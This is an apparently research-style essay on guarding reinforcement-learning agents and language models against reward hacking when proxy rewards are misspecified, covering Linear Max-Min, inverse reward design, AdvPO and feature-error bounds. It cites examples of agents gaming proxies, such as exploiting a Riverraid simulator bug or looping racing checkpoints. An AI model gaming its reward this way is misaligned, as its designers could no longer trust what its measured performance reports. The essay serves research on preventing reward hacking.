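The implementation of Linear Max-Min still trains a discriminator to estimate the density ratio, except in environments with discrete states and actions, where it counts visits instead. It needs the ratio only because it estimates the reference policy's averages from the current policy's runs. This is a strange choice, because the algorithm has already collected runs from the reference policy to normalise the proxy. The designer could calculate the averages from those runs once, before training, and leave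 out the discriminator.

The detour costs time. On one graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured these approximate training times:

| | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, original code | 5 hours | 14 hours |
| ORPO with a fully trained discriminator | 10 hours | 19 hours |
| Max-Min | 10 hours | 19 hours |
| Linear Max-Min | 10 hours | 19 hours |

The last three differ by less than an hour in each task, and Liu and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to training the discriminator. Without that training, Linear Max-Min might take about as long as the original ORPO, or less.

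Using a density ratio to reweight the new policy's data can also make the estimates worse. On the two-lane road, the reference policy drives slowly half the time, so its average for the speed feature is 0. Suppose the new policy drives slowly only 0.1% of the time. Each slow step in its data then needs a weight of 500 to represent the reference policy correctly. A batch of 1,000 independent steps has a 37% chance of containing no slow steps, in which case the estimated average would be about 0.5 instead of 0, even with a perfect density ratio. The problem gets worse as the new policy moves further from the reference policy, which is also when the adversary matters most.

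### Costs that grow with the number of features

The linear method has to invert or whiten a $k\times k$ matrix. As Liu and colleagues point out, this takes memory proportional to $k^2$ and time proportional to $k^3$. The computation is negligible with three features. With 1,000, it takes on the order of a billion operations, which a modern computer performs quickly. With 100,000, the matrix alone would fill 80 gigabytes, and inverting it would take about a million times as long as with 1,000. The published algorithm repeats the calculation in every iteration, but a matrix estimated once from the reference policy's data would not need to be inverted again.

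The usual shortcut for large matrices is to keep the directions in which the features vary most and drop the rest. Liu and colleagues warn against this, because inversion turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest. Take two normalised features with a correlation of 0.99. The eigenvalues are 1.99, for the direction in which both rise together, and 0.01, for the direction in which they move apart. A policy that raises one feature by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1 has

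$$D^2 = \frac{0.1^2+0.1^2}{0.01} = 2.$$

If the designer drops the small eigenvalue, $D^2$ becomes 0 and the adversary no longer responds to this change, even though separating two features that normally move together is a typical way to exploit a proxy.

A gentler remedy is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue. Adding 0.01 here gives $D^2 = 1$, so the penalty shrinks but does not disappear. Adding the constant is equivalent to also limiting the size of the weights, which may be reasonable if the designer can say how large they could plausibly be.

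Small eigenvalues also increase the amount of data needed. If a feature has a standard deviation of only 0.01 under the reference policy, an error of 0.05 in its average looks like a change of five standard deviations. The reference policy therefore needs to vary every feature by more than a tiny amount, because an invertible matrix can still be so close to singular that ordinary sampling noise determines the worst-case weights.

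These savings disappear if the reward is a neural network and the adversary can also change its inner layers. According to Liu and colleagues, there may then be no formula for the worst reward, so the designer would have to alternate between training the adversary and training the policy. This takes more computation and may stop at a reward that is not the worst one, making the calculated worst-case return too optimistic.

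### Rewards that change between episodes

The same assumption helps in online learning, where the rewards actually change between episodes and regret is the total shortfall across all episodes.

Linear rewards let an algorithm protect users' privacy with a smaller increase in regret. The algorithm adds random noise to what it releases about users' rewards, so that nobody can infer one person's preferences. To protect arbitrary reward tables directly, the noise must grow with $\sqrt{SA}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With a million states and ten actions, that factor is about 3,200. If the rewards are weighted sums of known features, the algorithm can add noise to the weights instead, and the effect on regret grows only with the logarithm of $S$ and $A$.

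Some methods that assume linear rewards also have guarantees of faster learning. In He's summary of earlier work, the regret over $N$ episodes grows like $N^{3/4}$ for a method that does not require linear rewards, and like $\sqrt N$ for two that do. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes 16 times as many episodes at the $N^{3/4}$ rate, but only 4 times as many at the $\sqrt N$ rate. These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so they do not prove that learning with general rewards must be slower. He's own bound is also $N^{3/4}$, even with linear rewards, because the algorithm updates its policy only occasionally to limit how much private information it releases.

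In those studies, the learner sees the whole reward function after each episode. In *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026) let it see only the episode's total loss. They represent each policy by its expected features, so choosing a policy means choosing a point in a set of feature vectors. The exact shape of this set depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know, so it starts with a region that is too large and proposes points in it. For each point, a procedure similar to the conditional gradient method either finds a mixture of policies that comes close to the point or removes a part of the region that includes the point.

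This is the first algorithm for the problem that achieves $\sqrt N$ regret in polynomial time. An earlier method had the same rate but had to estimate the features of exponentially many policies. With $k$ features and $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, the new bound is $k^5H^{9/2}\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states. With 10 features and 10 steps per episode, the bound falls below the largest possible total loss only after about $10^{17}$ episodes. The algorithm also requires both the rewards and the transition probabilities to be linear in the known features.

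## Where do the features and the range of weights come from?

All of these methods need a list of features and a range of plausible weights. Liu and colleagues assume the designer knows the features, and take the range of weights from the correlation with the proxy. Other researchers have learned the features from data, and have inferred the weights from the setting in which a designer wrote the proxy, from people's comparisons, and from differences between users.

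### Are rewards really weighted sums?

Liu and colleagues defend the linear form partly on the grounds that many real tasks have rewards that are naturally close to weighted sums of interpretable features. For traffic control, they suggest commute time, speed, acceleration and headway. The traffic proxy in their own experiment leaves out commute time, which shows how easily such a list can be incomplete. Asking people for their criteria may not fill the gaps, because people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one behaviour to another, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

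A complete list of criteria does not guarantee that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A weighted sum gives each feature a fixed weight, so an extra metre of headway is worth the same whether the gap is two metres or fifty. Blood glucose is dangerous both when it is too high and when it is too low, and no weight on the glucose level can penalise both. The designer needs medical knowledge to build a feature that can, such as the squared distance from a healthy level. Similarly, if a robot should collect a parcel before visiting the customer, the weighted sum needs a feature that records whether the robot arrived with the parcel.

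Every reward can be written as a weighted sum of some features. In a small problem, the designer can give each state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so that the weights are the rewards. But an adversary that can reweight these features can choose any reward, as in Max-Min, so restricting it to these features has no effect.

On the two-lane road, one extra feature is enough to cause this. Let $f_3 = f_1 f_2$, which is 1 for driving fast in the left lane or slowly in the right lane, and −1 otherwise. Together, speed, lane and $f_3$ can express every reward on the four situations, up to an added constant. Policy A, which sorts its speeds by lane, averages 0.48 on $f_3$. Including $f_3$ raises its squared feature distance from 0.2704 to 0.2704 + 0.48² = 0.5008, which equals its chi-squared divergence. Its guaranteed return falls from 0.312 to −0.072.

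The caution returns gradually as the designer adds features. Suppose a policy raises the proxy by half a standard deviation and, as a side effect, shifts $m$ other uncorrelated features by a tenth of a standard deviation each. With $r=0.6$, its worst-case return is $0.3 - 0.08\sqrt m$, which is 0.19 with two such features and drops below zero with 15. Listing everything the simulator measures is therefore not a safe default, because each extra feature gives the adversary something else to penalise, even though it also protects against a possible omission.

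The linear form is most convincing when the designer has the right criteria but the wrong weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many failures to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up, as when a racing agent loops through checkpoints for points and never finishes. Different weights would fix that. They attribute other failures to designers who do not foresee what an agent will do, such as exploiting a bug in the simulator, and in those cases the existing features may not measure the problem at all.

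Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also assume linearity only for a proof. Their theorem requires the true return to be linear in known features of the agent's trajectory, but their practical method trains a neural network to correct the proxy. Papers often assume linearity only to prove a result, so the popularity of linear rewards in theoretical work is not evidence that real rewards are linear.

### Three tasks without a linear version

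Liu and colleagues describe training both Max-Min and Linear Max-Min in five environments, but they report Linear Max-Min results only for traffic and the pandemic. They explain why they left it out of the other three.

The glucose proxy has only one feature, so the linear adversary has nothing to choose. The simulator provides many health measures that could serve as features, but Liu and colleagues say that choosing a suitable combination takes clinical knowledge, and that arbitrary features could produce a proxy with little or no correlation with the true reward. This counts against the claim that features come naturally, because the task has many measurements but no usable list of features.

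In the tomato task, an agent waters plants in a small grid world. The true reward counts watered tomatoes, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. Liu and colleagues say that this reward is hard to express in a clean feature-based form. From their description, though, the number of watered tomatoes and an indicator for the sprinkler's square, whose true weight is zero, seem to be enough. The difficulty is instead that a designer who knew to list the sprinkler separately would probably not have rewarded it.

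In the third task, a language model writes responses to prompts. A neural network with 70 million parameters provides the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward. Liu and colleagues treat each network's score as a single feature, which again makes the linear version trivial. They could have used more features, because the last step in such a network is usually a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of learned features.

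### Estimating the correlation

In Linear Max-Min, the correlation $r$ determines how far the weights may differ from the proxy's. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $r$ if the designer can obtain the true reward for some of the reference policy's steps. The designer computes the sample correlation and uses Fisher's z-transformation, a standard statistical method, to get a confidence interval. With 100 independent steps and a sample correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71, and the lower end is the cautious choice.

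With only a few features, it would be better to use the same labels to fit an ordinary regression of the true reward on the features. This would estimate the weights themselves, and the leftover error would show how much the features miss. When no such labels exist, Liu and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret over all values of $r$, but they have not tested this.

Two proxies with the same correlation $r$ can also lead to different training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of language-model training and finds that some errors in the proxy are harmless and others help. For example, training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre outputs that the model already produces often, and a proxy that wrongly gives these outputs a low score helps the model move past them. These differences do not affect the max-min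 guarantee, which concerns the finished policy, but they are a reason not to choose between proxies by $r$ alone.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, get the range of weights from the setting the designer had in mind. They treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, and assume that a designer is likely to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environment it was meant for. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the proxy's weights, $\theta$ the true weights, and $\psi(\tilde\theta)$ the average features that an agent collects in that environment when it follows the proxy. Then

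$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(\tilde\theta)\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(\tilde\theta)\big)}{\sum_{\theta'}\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(\theta')\big)}.$$

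Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, the agent's belief before it sees the proxy, and the result is the posterior. The sum runs over all the proxies the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each one, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways, by using a sample of proxies or by summing over possible routes instead. The second approximation amounts to treating the proxy as $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour.

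They tested the method in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer's map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer never considered. In the simplest version, the robot has a feature that detects lava. No route on the designer's map crosses lava, so the lava weight cancels out of the formula and its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. If the prior spreads the lava weight evenly between −1 and 1, the lowest of 50 samples averages −0.96, and the robot goes around the lava.

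In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree on the designer's map. On the test maps, the first sensor registers lava as grass and the second registers it as the target. The robot cannot tell from the designer's proxy which sensor should count, so it heads for a target that both sensors register as the target. A robot that takes the proxy literally may go to the lava.

The hardest version has no lava detector. Each terrain type produces 50 random numbers from its own distribution, and the designer fits a proxy to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. When the proxy was a weighted sum of the raw numbers, the robot still avoided lava. When a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known types, every method did worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The raw numbers for lava differ from those for other terrain in ways that different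 weights can pick up, and the classifier removes much of that difference.

If the reference policy never meets lava, the r-correlated adversary can give the lava detector an arbitrarily large weight, whereas the prior in inverse reward design keeps that weight finite. How strongly the robot avoids something new therefore depends mostly on the prior, which the designer also has to choose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that worst-case planning depends on where the features are zero. If the features are shifted so that a particular action scores 0 on all of them, the agent chooses that action unless an alternative is better under every sampled weighting. Of the three reference points they compared, the average features from the designer's environment worked best. Subtracting this average is much like centring the features on the reference policy.

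They also let the adversary choose new weights at each step instead of one set for the whole route. This makes the adversary rectangular, and so more pessimistic, but it worked much better in their tests. They suspect this is because the number of samples was limited. With one choice for the whole route, a single sample has to contain the worst weight for every terrain.

The method's inventors acknowledge two limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs a weighted sum of the features that comes close to the true reward, which is unlikely if, for example, the features are the red, green and blue values of each cell.

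A third problem is more serious for reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that inverse reward design assumes the proxy leads to near-optimal behaviour, which is false in their test environments, including the traffic task. In that task, the proxy leads to a blocked ramp on the highway it was written for, and inverse reward design would treat the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wants. The correlation does not have this problem, because it depends on how the reference policy drives.

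Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards can differ in form from the possible proxies. A designer could write a proxy with three features while the agent considers weights on thirty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one posterior. Including an environment with lava would then narrow the range of weights for lava. However, this method maximises the average reward under the posterior, so the remaining uncertainty does not make the agent more cautious.

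### Searching the last layer of a reward model

Developers of language models often train a neural network, called a reward model, on people's comparisons of responses. The network converts a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called the embedding. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward. The reward is therefore linear in the embedding, and the plausible weights are those that fit the comparisons about equally well.

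Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated weights is at most about

$$C\sqrt{\frac{k+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, for $k$ features, $n$ comparisons and some constant $C$. With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.024 for 3 features and 0.64 for 4,096, a typical embedding size for a model with 7 billion parameters. To match the smaller figure with 4,096 features would take nearly 7 million comparisons. The error is also uneven. Zhu and colleagues measure it with a matrix built from the differences between the two responses in each pair, so the comparisons reveal little about features on which the responses seldom differed.

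Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turned this idea into a training method, AdvPO. It trains the language model against the worst last-layer weights in a region around the estimate $\hat\theta$. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the model's responses minus that of some acceptable reference responses. The worst-case advantage over the reference responses is then

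$$\hat\theta^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where $b$ sets the size of the region, the $e_i$ are the embeddings of all responses in the comparison data, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The penalty is again a distance between feature expectations. But here the data for the matrix come from the comparisons and not from the reference policy, and the constant $\lambda$ does the job of a prior. If a feature is 0 throughout the data, its weight can differ from the estimate by at most $b/\sqrt\lambda$.

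Earlier methods penalised each response separately for its own uncertainty, which makes the model more cautious than a joint penalty on the average embedding. Suppose two equally likely responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), with $M$ equal to the identity, $b=0.5$ and no reference responses. The separate penalties are about 0.71 each, but the average embedding is (1, 0), so the joint penalty is only 0.5. An error in the second weight that lowers one response's reward raises the other's, so no single set of weights can lower both rewards as much as the separate penalties assume. Separate penalties correspond to a rectangular reward set, and the joint penalty corresponds to a coupled one.

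Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and a smaller one as the proxy. Under ordinary PPO, the proxy score kept rising after the larger model's score started to fall, while AdvPO kept the larger model's score high. They then trained on real human preferences for dialogue and summaries, and had a combination of GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting responses.

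| AdvPO against | Dialogue: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Separate penalty for each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but only part of its advantage comes from the adversary. On summaries, its lead over PPO shrinks from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference responses. Those responses were good for summaries but uneven in quality for dialogue, which may be why the gains on dialogue were smaller.

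One weakness of the theory behind AdvPO is that it assumes an infinitely wide network. Another is how it treats reward error that the last layer cannot express. The bound covers this error with a constant, which Zhang and colleagues drop because it is the same for every response. But the constant is only an upper limit. The actual error may be large for some responses and small for others, so the adversary may miss errors that matter.

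The matrix $M$ can also make the weights look more certain than they are. It adds up whole embeddings, but people's choices depend only on the differences between them. If both responses in every pair open with a polite greeting, AdvPO treats the weight on greetings as well measured, even though the comparisons provide no information about it.

Using learned features also removes much of the linear form's appeal. Nobody knows what the 1,000th number in an embedding means, so a designer can't interpret its worst-case weight or say whether the weight should be positive. The features may also change during training. Zhu and colleagues mention that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this type, reward training could change the whole reward network, not just the last layer.

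### Different people, different weights

So far, the range of weights has represented uncertainty about one true reward. It can also represent disagreement between people, which more data will not remove. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Any single answer disappoints about half of them, but a system given each user's preference can satisfy everyone.

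Their method learns a set of features from many people's comparisons, using anonymous labels to tell the raters apart. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes a few comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same form, with a weight for each user on each of several learned base rewards. This second method needs data in which several people judge each prompt.

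Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a reward model's measured error can be from its real error across all users. The number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons. Suppose the variance in errors is 0.05 both between users and within each user's answers, on a scale where the largest error is 1. At 95% confidence, 1,000 comparisons from 100 raters give a bound of 0.077, and 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 raters give 0.028. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would only reduce the bound from 0.077 to 0.074.

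A max-min policy trained on the full range of users' weights protects whoever is worst off, even if nobody else shares that person's weights. This may be right for a shared system such as traffic control. It would be needlessly cautious for a chatbot that can adapt to each user, because the range only has to cover the uncertainty about that user's weights.

Features with a clear meaning are still possible for language tasks. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people say which example they prefer and which features matter to them, and the experimenters fit linear rewards to the answers. The experimenters do not ask which features are irrelevant, partly because there could be too many. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) has a language model propose the features, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by importance. The ranking sets the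 prior. The $i$-th feature gets a scaling factor of $1.2-0.12i$, so lower-ranked features have a narrower range of weights. This would be a risky way to set the range for an adversary, because the adversary would have the least freedom on the features that the language model underrated.

A weighted rubric is similar. A grader, often another language model, checks a response against a list of items, and the reward is the weighted sum of the results. Liu and colleagues mention the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues (2024) as a recent example of linear rewards with interpretable features.

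Rubrics make it easy to state limits on the weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the correct dose and 1 point for each of five style items. A well-written answer with the wrong dose can then beat a badly written one with the right dose, 5 points to 4. The designer can prevent this by requiring the dose to weigh more than all the style items together, and can apply the same rule to the weights the adversary chooses.

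To fix some mistakes, the designer has to change an item rather than its weight. Advice to see a doctor is valuable if the symptoms are serious and a nuisance if they are trivial, but a weighted sum awards the same points in both cases. The designer can rewrite the item as "recommends a doctor if the symptoms require it", but the grader then has to judge how serious the symptoms are. If it judges wrongly, an adversary that changes only the weights can't correct the error.

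## How can the feature set be wrong, and what can each error cost?

An adversary that only reweights known features protects the agent only against mistakes in their weights. If the true reward depends on anything else, it lies outside the adversarial reward set, and the worst-case return is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's true return. The harm from this feature misspecification depends on what is wrong with the feature list and how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

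### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three classes. In a misweighting, the proxy and the true reward include the same considerations but weight them differently, as when a traffic proxy penalises acceleration too little. In an ontological error, the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average velocity and average commute time for congestion. In a scope error, the proxy measures something over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

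The linear adversary covers only misweighting, where the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the proxy. The adversary can choose that reward provided it has correlation $r$ with the proxy and its weights have the permitted signs. With an ontological error, no weights on the features give the true reward. For example, no weighting of velocity, acceleration and headway gives commute time in every situation. With a scope error, the features omit places that matter, and no weight on highway speeds can measure the speeds on local streets.

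Misweighting was also the least harmful class of error in experiments by Pan and colleagues. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks and trained networks of increasing size on them. The true reward fell in five cases: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Reweighting cannot repair the last two kinds of error, which account for four of the five failures. But nine hand-made proxies are a small sample, and the number of failures depends on what the experimenters vary. For example, a proxy for the Atari game Riverraid that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as the network grew, but it did when training ran longer.

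Whether an error counts as misweighting depends on the list of features as well as on the proxy. If the designer lists commute time alongside velocity, the traffic proxy misweights commute time by giving it a weight of zero, and the adversary can put weight on it. Listing the speeds on local streets likewise turns the city's scope error into a misweighting. The designer doesn't have to change the proxy but does have to think of the missing quantity, and every addition to the list makes the agent more cautious.

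Liu and colleagues report results for Linear Max-Min on two tasks, both with errors that are ontological under this classification. The traffic proxy replaces commute time with velocity. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, which has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections. So neither true reward is in the set that Linear Max-Min trains against.

### Five errors in a list of features

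The three classes describe proxies. For a list of features, it is more useful to separate five errors:

| Error | Example | Closest class of proxy error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Speeds on local streets | Scope or ontological |
| Substitute | Velocity in place of commute time | Ontological |
| Missing interaction | Speed and lane, but not which speeds go with which lane | Ontological |
| Redundant feature | The lane, when the designer does not care about it | Misweighting |
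| Feature whose meaning changes | Time survived in a game, once a bug has stopped the game's progress | None |

A missing feature can be harmless. In Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, the owner cares equally about three rooms, and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. This proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. But if the kitchen matters one and a half times as much as each of the other rooms, the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. Their rule of thumb is that a proxy can omit details if together they matter less than any single detail it keeps. The rule is for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, and it is of little use for a task with thousands of possible side effects.

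A missing interaction is easy to overlook because the features themselves are already on the list. The political cost in the pandemic task looks like an example. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both the average use of intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. They explain that this may be politically damaging, because people resent strict rules when they see few signs of infection. The problem is the combination of strict rules and low infections, which a policy can produce often while keeping both averages low.

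A redundant feature can stop the agent from improving, but it cannot lead to reward hacking. The true reward stays in the adversary's set, with a weight of zero on the extra feature, so the guarantee still holds. The reference policy has a return of 0 under every reward in the set, so a policy that maximises the worst-case return never has a return below 0 under any of them.

### The cost of the residual reward

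For the errors that do break the guarantee, the geometry of the earlier derivations gives the exact worst case. Suppose the true reward $R$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and correlation $r$ with the proxy, and that the proxy is a weighted sum of the features. Fit $R$ as closely as possible with the centred features, weighting each state-action pair by the time the reference policy spends there:

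$$R = \theta^\top\bar\phi + e.$$

The residual reward $e$ is the part of the true reward that the features do not explain. It has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with every feature. Let $b$ be its standard deviation, so $b^2$ is the share of the true reward's variance that the features leave unexplained. The proxy alone explains $r^2$ of the variance, so $b$ is at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

Split the density ratio in the same way, into a part that the features can match and a remainder:

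$$L = 1 + \Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi + L_{\text{rest}}.$$

The squared length of $L_{\text{rest}}$ is $\chi^2 - D^2$, the gap between the chi-squared divergence and the squared feature distance. The policy's return is the dot product of $L$ and $R$. The residual is at right angles to the features, and so is $L_{\text{rest}}$, so only two terms remain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] = \theta^\top\Delta + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L_{\text{rest}}\,e] \;\ge\; \theta^\top\Delta - b\sqrt{\chi^2-D^2}.$$

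The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when the residual penalises exactly the changes in behaviour that the features miss. The linear adversary's guarantee can therefore be too high by at most $b\sqrt{\chi^2-D^2}$.

If the designer knows $b$, the best possible guarantee is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2-b^2}\,\sqrt{D^2-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2} - b\sqrt{\chi^2-D^2}.$$

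This is the worst case for weighted sums of the features when $b=0$, and the Max-Min worst case when $b$ is chosen to minimize it. The unrestricted adversary in effect chooses both what the features miss in the true reward and how much they miss.

Linear Max-Min does nothing to keep $\chi^2-D^2$ small, because its objective depends only on the policy's feature expectations. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that took up 0.1% of the reference policy's time, and its feature expectations hardly change, then $\sqrt{\chi^2-D^2}$ is about 3.1. A residual with $b = 0.1$, which accounts for only 1% of the true reward's variance, can then lower the policy's expected true reward by 0.31 standard deviations, about as much as policy A's whole guaranteed improvement on the two-lane road.

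A small amount of variance can do a lot of harm because $b$ is an average over the reference policy's behaviour. With $b = 0.1$, the residual can still be as low as −3.2 in a situation that makes up 0.1% of that behaviour. Pan and colleagues likewise found that agents hacked their rewards even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated in most of the tasks.

### A missing interaction on the two-lane road

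On the two-lane road, the adversary knows the features $f_1$ for speed and $f_2$ for the lane, and $r = 0.6$. Let the true reward be

$$R_{\text{true}} = 0.6f_1 - 0.8f_3,$$

where $f_3 = f_1f_2$ is the interaction between speed and lane. The unrestricted adversary chose this reward against policy A. It favours driving fast in the right lane and slowly in the left, and a designer could well want that, since slower traffic in Britain is supposed to keep left.

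The features miss the whole second term, so $b = 0.8$, the largest value possible with $r = 0.6$. Policy A averages 0.52 for speed and 0.48 for the interaction, so it earns 0.312 − 0.384 = −0.072 instead of the 0.312 guaranteed under the linear adversary. This is reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, since the reference policy earns 0. Policy B drives fast equally often in both lanes, averages 0 for the interaction and earns exactly the guaranteed 0.18.

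A less extreme true reward would do less harm. For policy A, $\sqrt{\chi^2-D^2} = 0.48$, so its guarantee with a known residual is $0.312 - 0.48b$. This stays above zero until $b$ reaches 0.65, when the features miss 42% of the variance, but it falls below B's 0.18 once $b$ exceeds 0.275. A therefore has the better worst case only if the two features explain more than about 92% of the true reward's variance.

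The same list also contains a redundant feature, $f_2$, which has no weight of its own in the true reward. Policy C drives fast in the left lane 50% of the time, fast in the right lane 25% and slowly in the left lane 25%. It averages 0.5 for speed, 0.5 for the lane and 0 for the interaction. The linear adversary gives the left lane a weight of −0.8, so C's guaranteed return is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Under the true reward, C earns 0.3, more than either of the other two policies.

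| Features the adversary may use | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and lane | **0.312** | 0.18 | −0.1 | A |
| Speed and interaction | −0.072 | 0.18 | **0.3** | C |
| Speed, lane and interaction | −0.072 | **0.18** | −0.1 | B |
| True return | −0.072 | 0.18 | 0.3 | |

The missing interaction turns an expected improvement into a loss. Once the interaction is on the list, the redundant lane feature causes a loss of 0.12, the difference between C and B. Max-Min would also select B.

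### Features that stop tracking the reward

A substitute often works well until the policy changes. Suppose the reference policy drives a kilometre at 18, 20 or 22 metres per second, equally often. The journeys take about 56, 50 and 45 seconds. A linear function of velocity explains 99.7% of the variance in these times, so $b$ is only about 0.06. But at 1 metre per second, the function predicts about 98 seconds, and the journey takes 1,000. The error is about 218 times the standard deviation of the journey times under the reference policy.

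The curve is the same everywhere, but the reference policy covers too little of it to show the bend. In other cases, the ordinary data contain no sign of the problem. Pan and colleagues trained agents to play Riverraid with a reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. In normal play the two agree, because a plane that survives longer scores points by passing more checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running, so they accumulated survival time without making progress.

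A feature of this kind can fit the true reward perfectly wherever the reference policy visits, so that $b = 0$. Once the policy visits somewhere new, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the formula gives no bound. The linear adversary still produces a finite guarantee, because it applies the same weights in the new situation. That is an advantage over Max-Min if the features mean the same thing there. If they don't, the guarantee is an extrapolation, and no amount of data from the reference policy can show whether it is right.

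### Bounds based on the largest error

We can get a bound that holds everywhere by assuming that the features fit the true reward to within a fixed error $\delta$ in every state-action pair, visited or not. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if two rewards never differ by more than $\delta$, the best policy for one loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total discounted reward under the other. The average loss per step is at most $2\delta$.

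Changing the reward by at most $\delta$ everywhere changes any policy's average return by at most $\delta$. The approximate reward may therefore overestimate the average return of the policy it ranks best by up to $\delta$, and underestimate that of the truly best policy by up to $\delta$. So the true average return of the policy it ranks best is at most $2\delta$ below the highest possible.

The 2016 paper uses this result for tasks whose rewards are exact weighted sums of the features. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend it to rewards that are not. Their agent already has policies for several old tasks. In a new task, it estimates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its loss in total discounted reward is at most

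$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\delta_{\text{features}} + \delta_{\text{tasks}} + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\delta_{\text{features}}$ is the largest difference between the true reward and an approximation built from the features, $\delta_{\text{tasks}}$ is the largest difference between that approximation and the reward of the nearest old task, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated values. They conclude that performance should "degrade gracefully" as the true reward moves away from what the features can express.

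Whether the decline is graceful depends on how you measure the distance. On the two-lane road, the missing term has magnitude 0.8 in every situation. Policy A's return under the expressible part, $0.6f_1$, is 0.312, so this kind of bound allows its true return to be as low as −0.488. The residual formula gives the actual return, −0.072, because it accounts for where A spends its time. For the crawling car, $\delta$ is at least 218 standard deviations, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

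Small errors can be harmless. In an experiment from the 2016 paper, an agent had to pick up good objects and avoid bad ones in four connected rooms, and the value of each type of object changed 250 times. One version of the agent knew features that predicted the rewards exactly. Others learned approximate features from the first 20 tasks and reached good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active in more places and so gave the agent more frequent feedback. But the later tasks changed only the values of the same objects, so the experiment did not test what happens when something new starts to affect the rewards.

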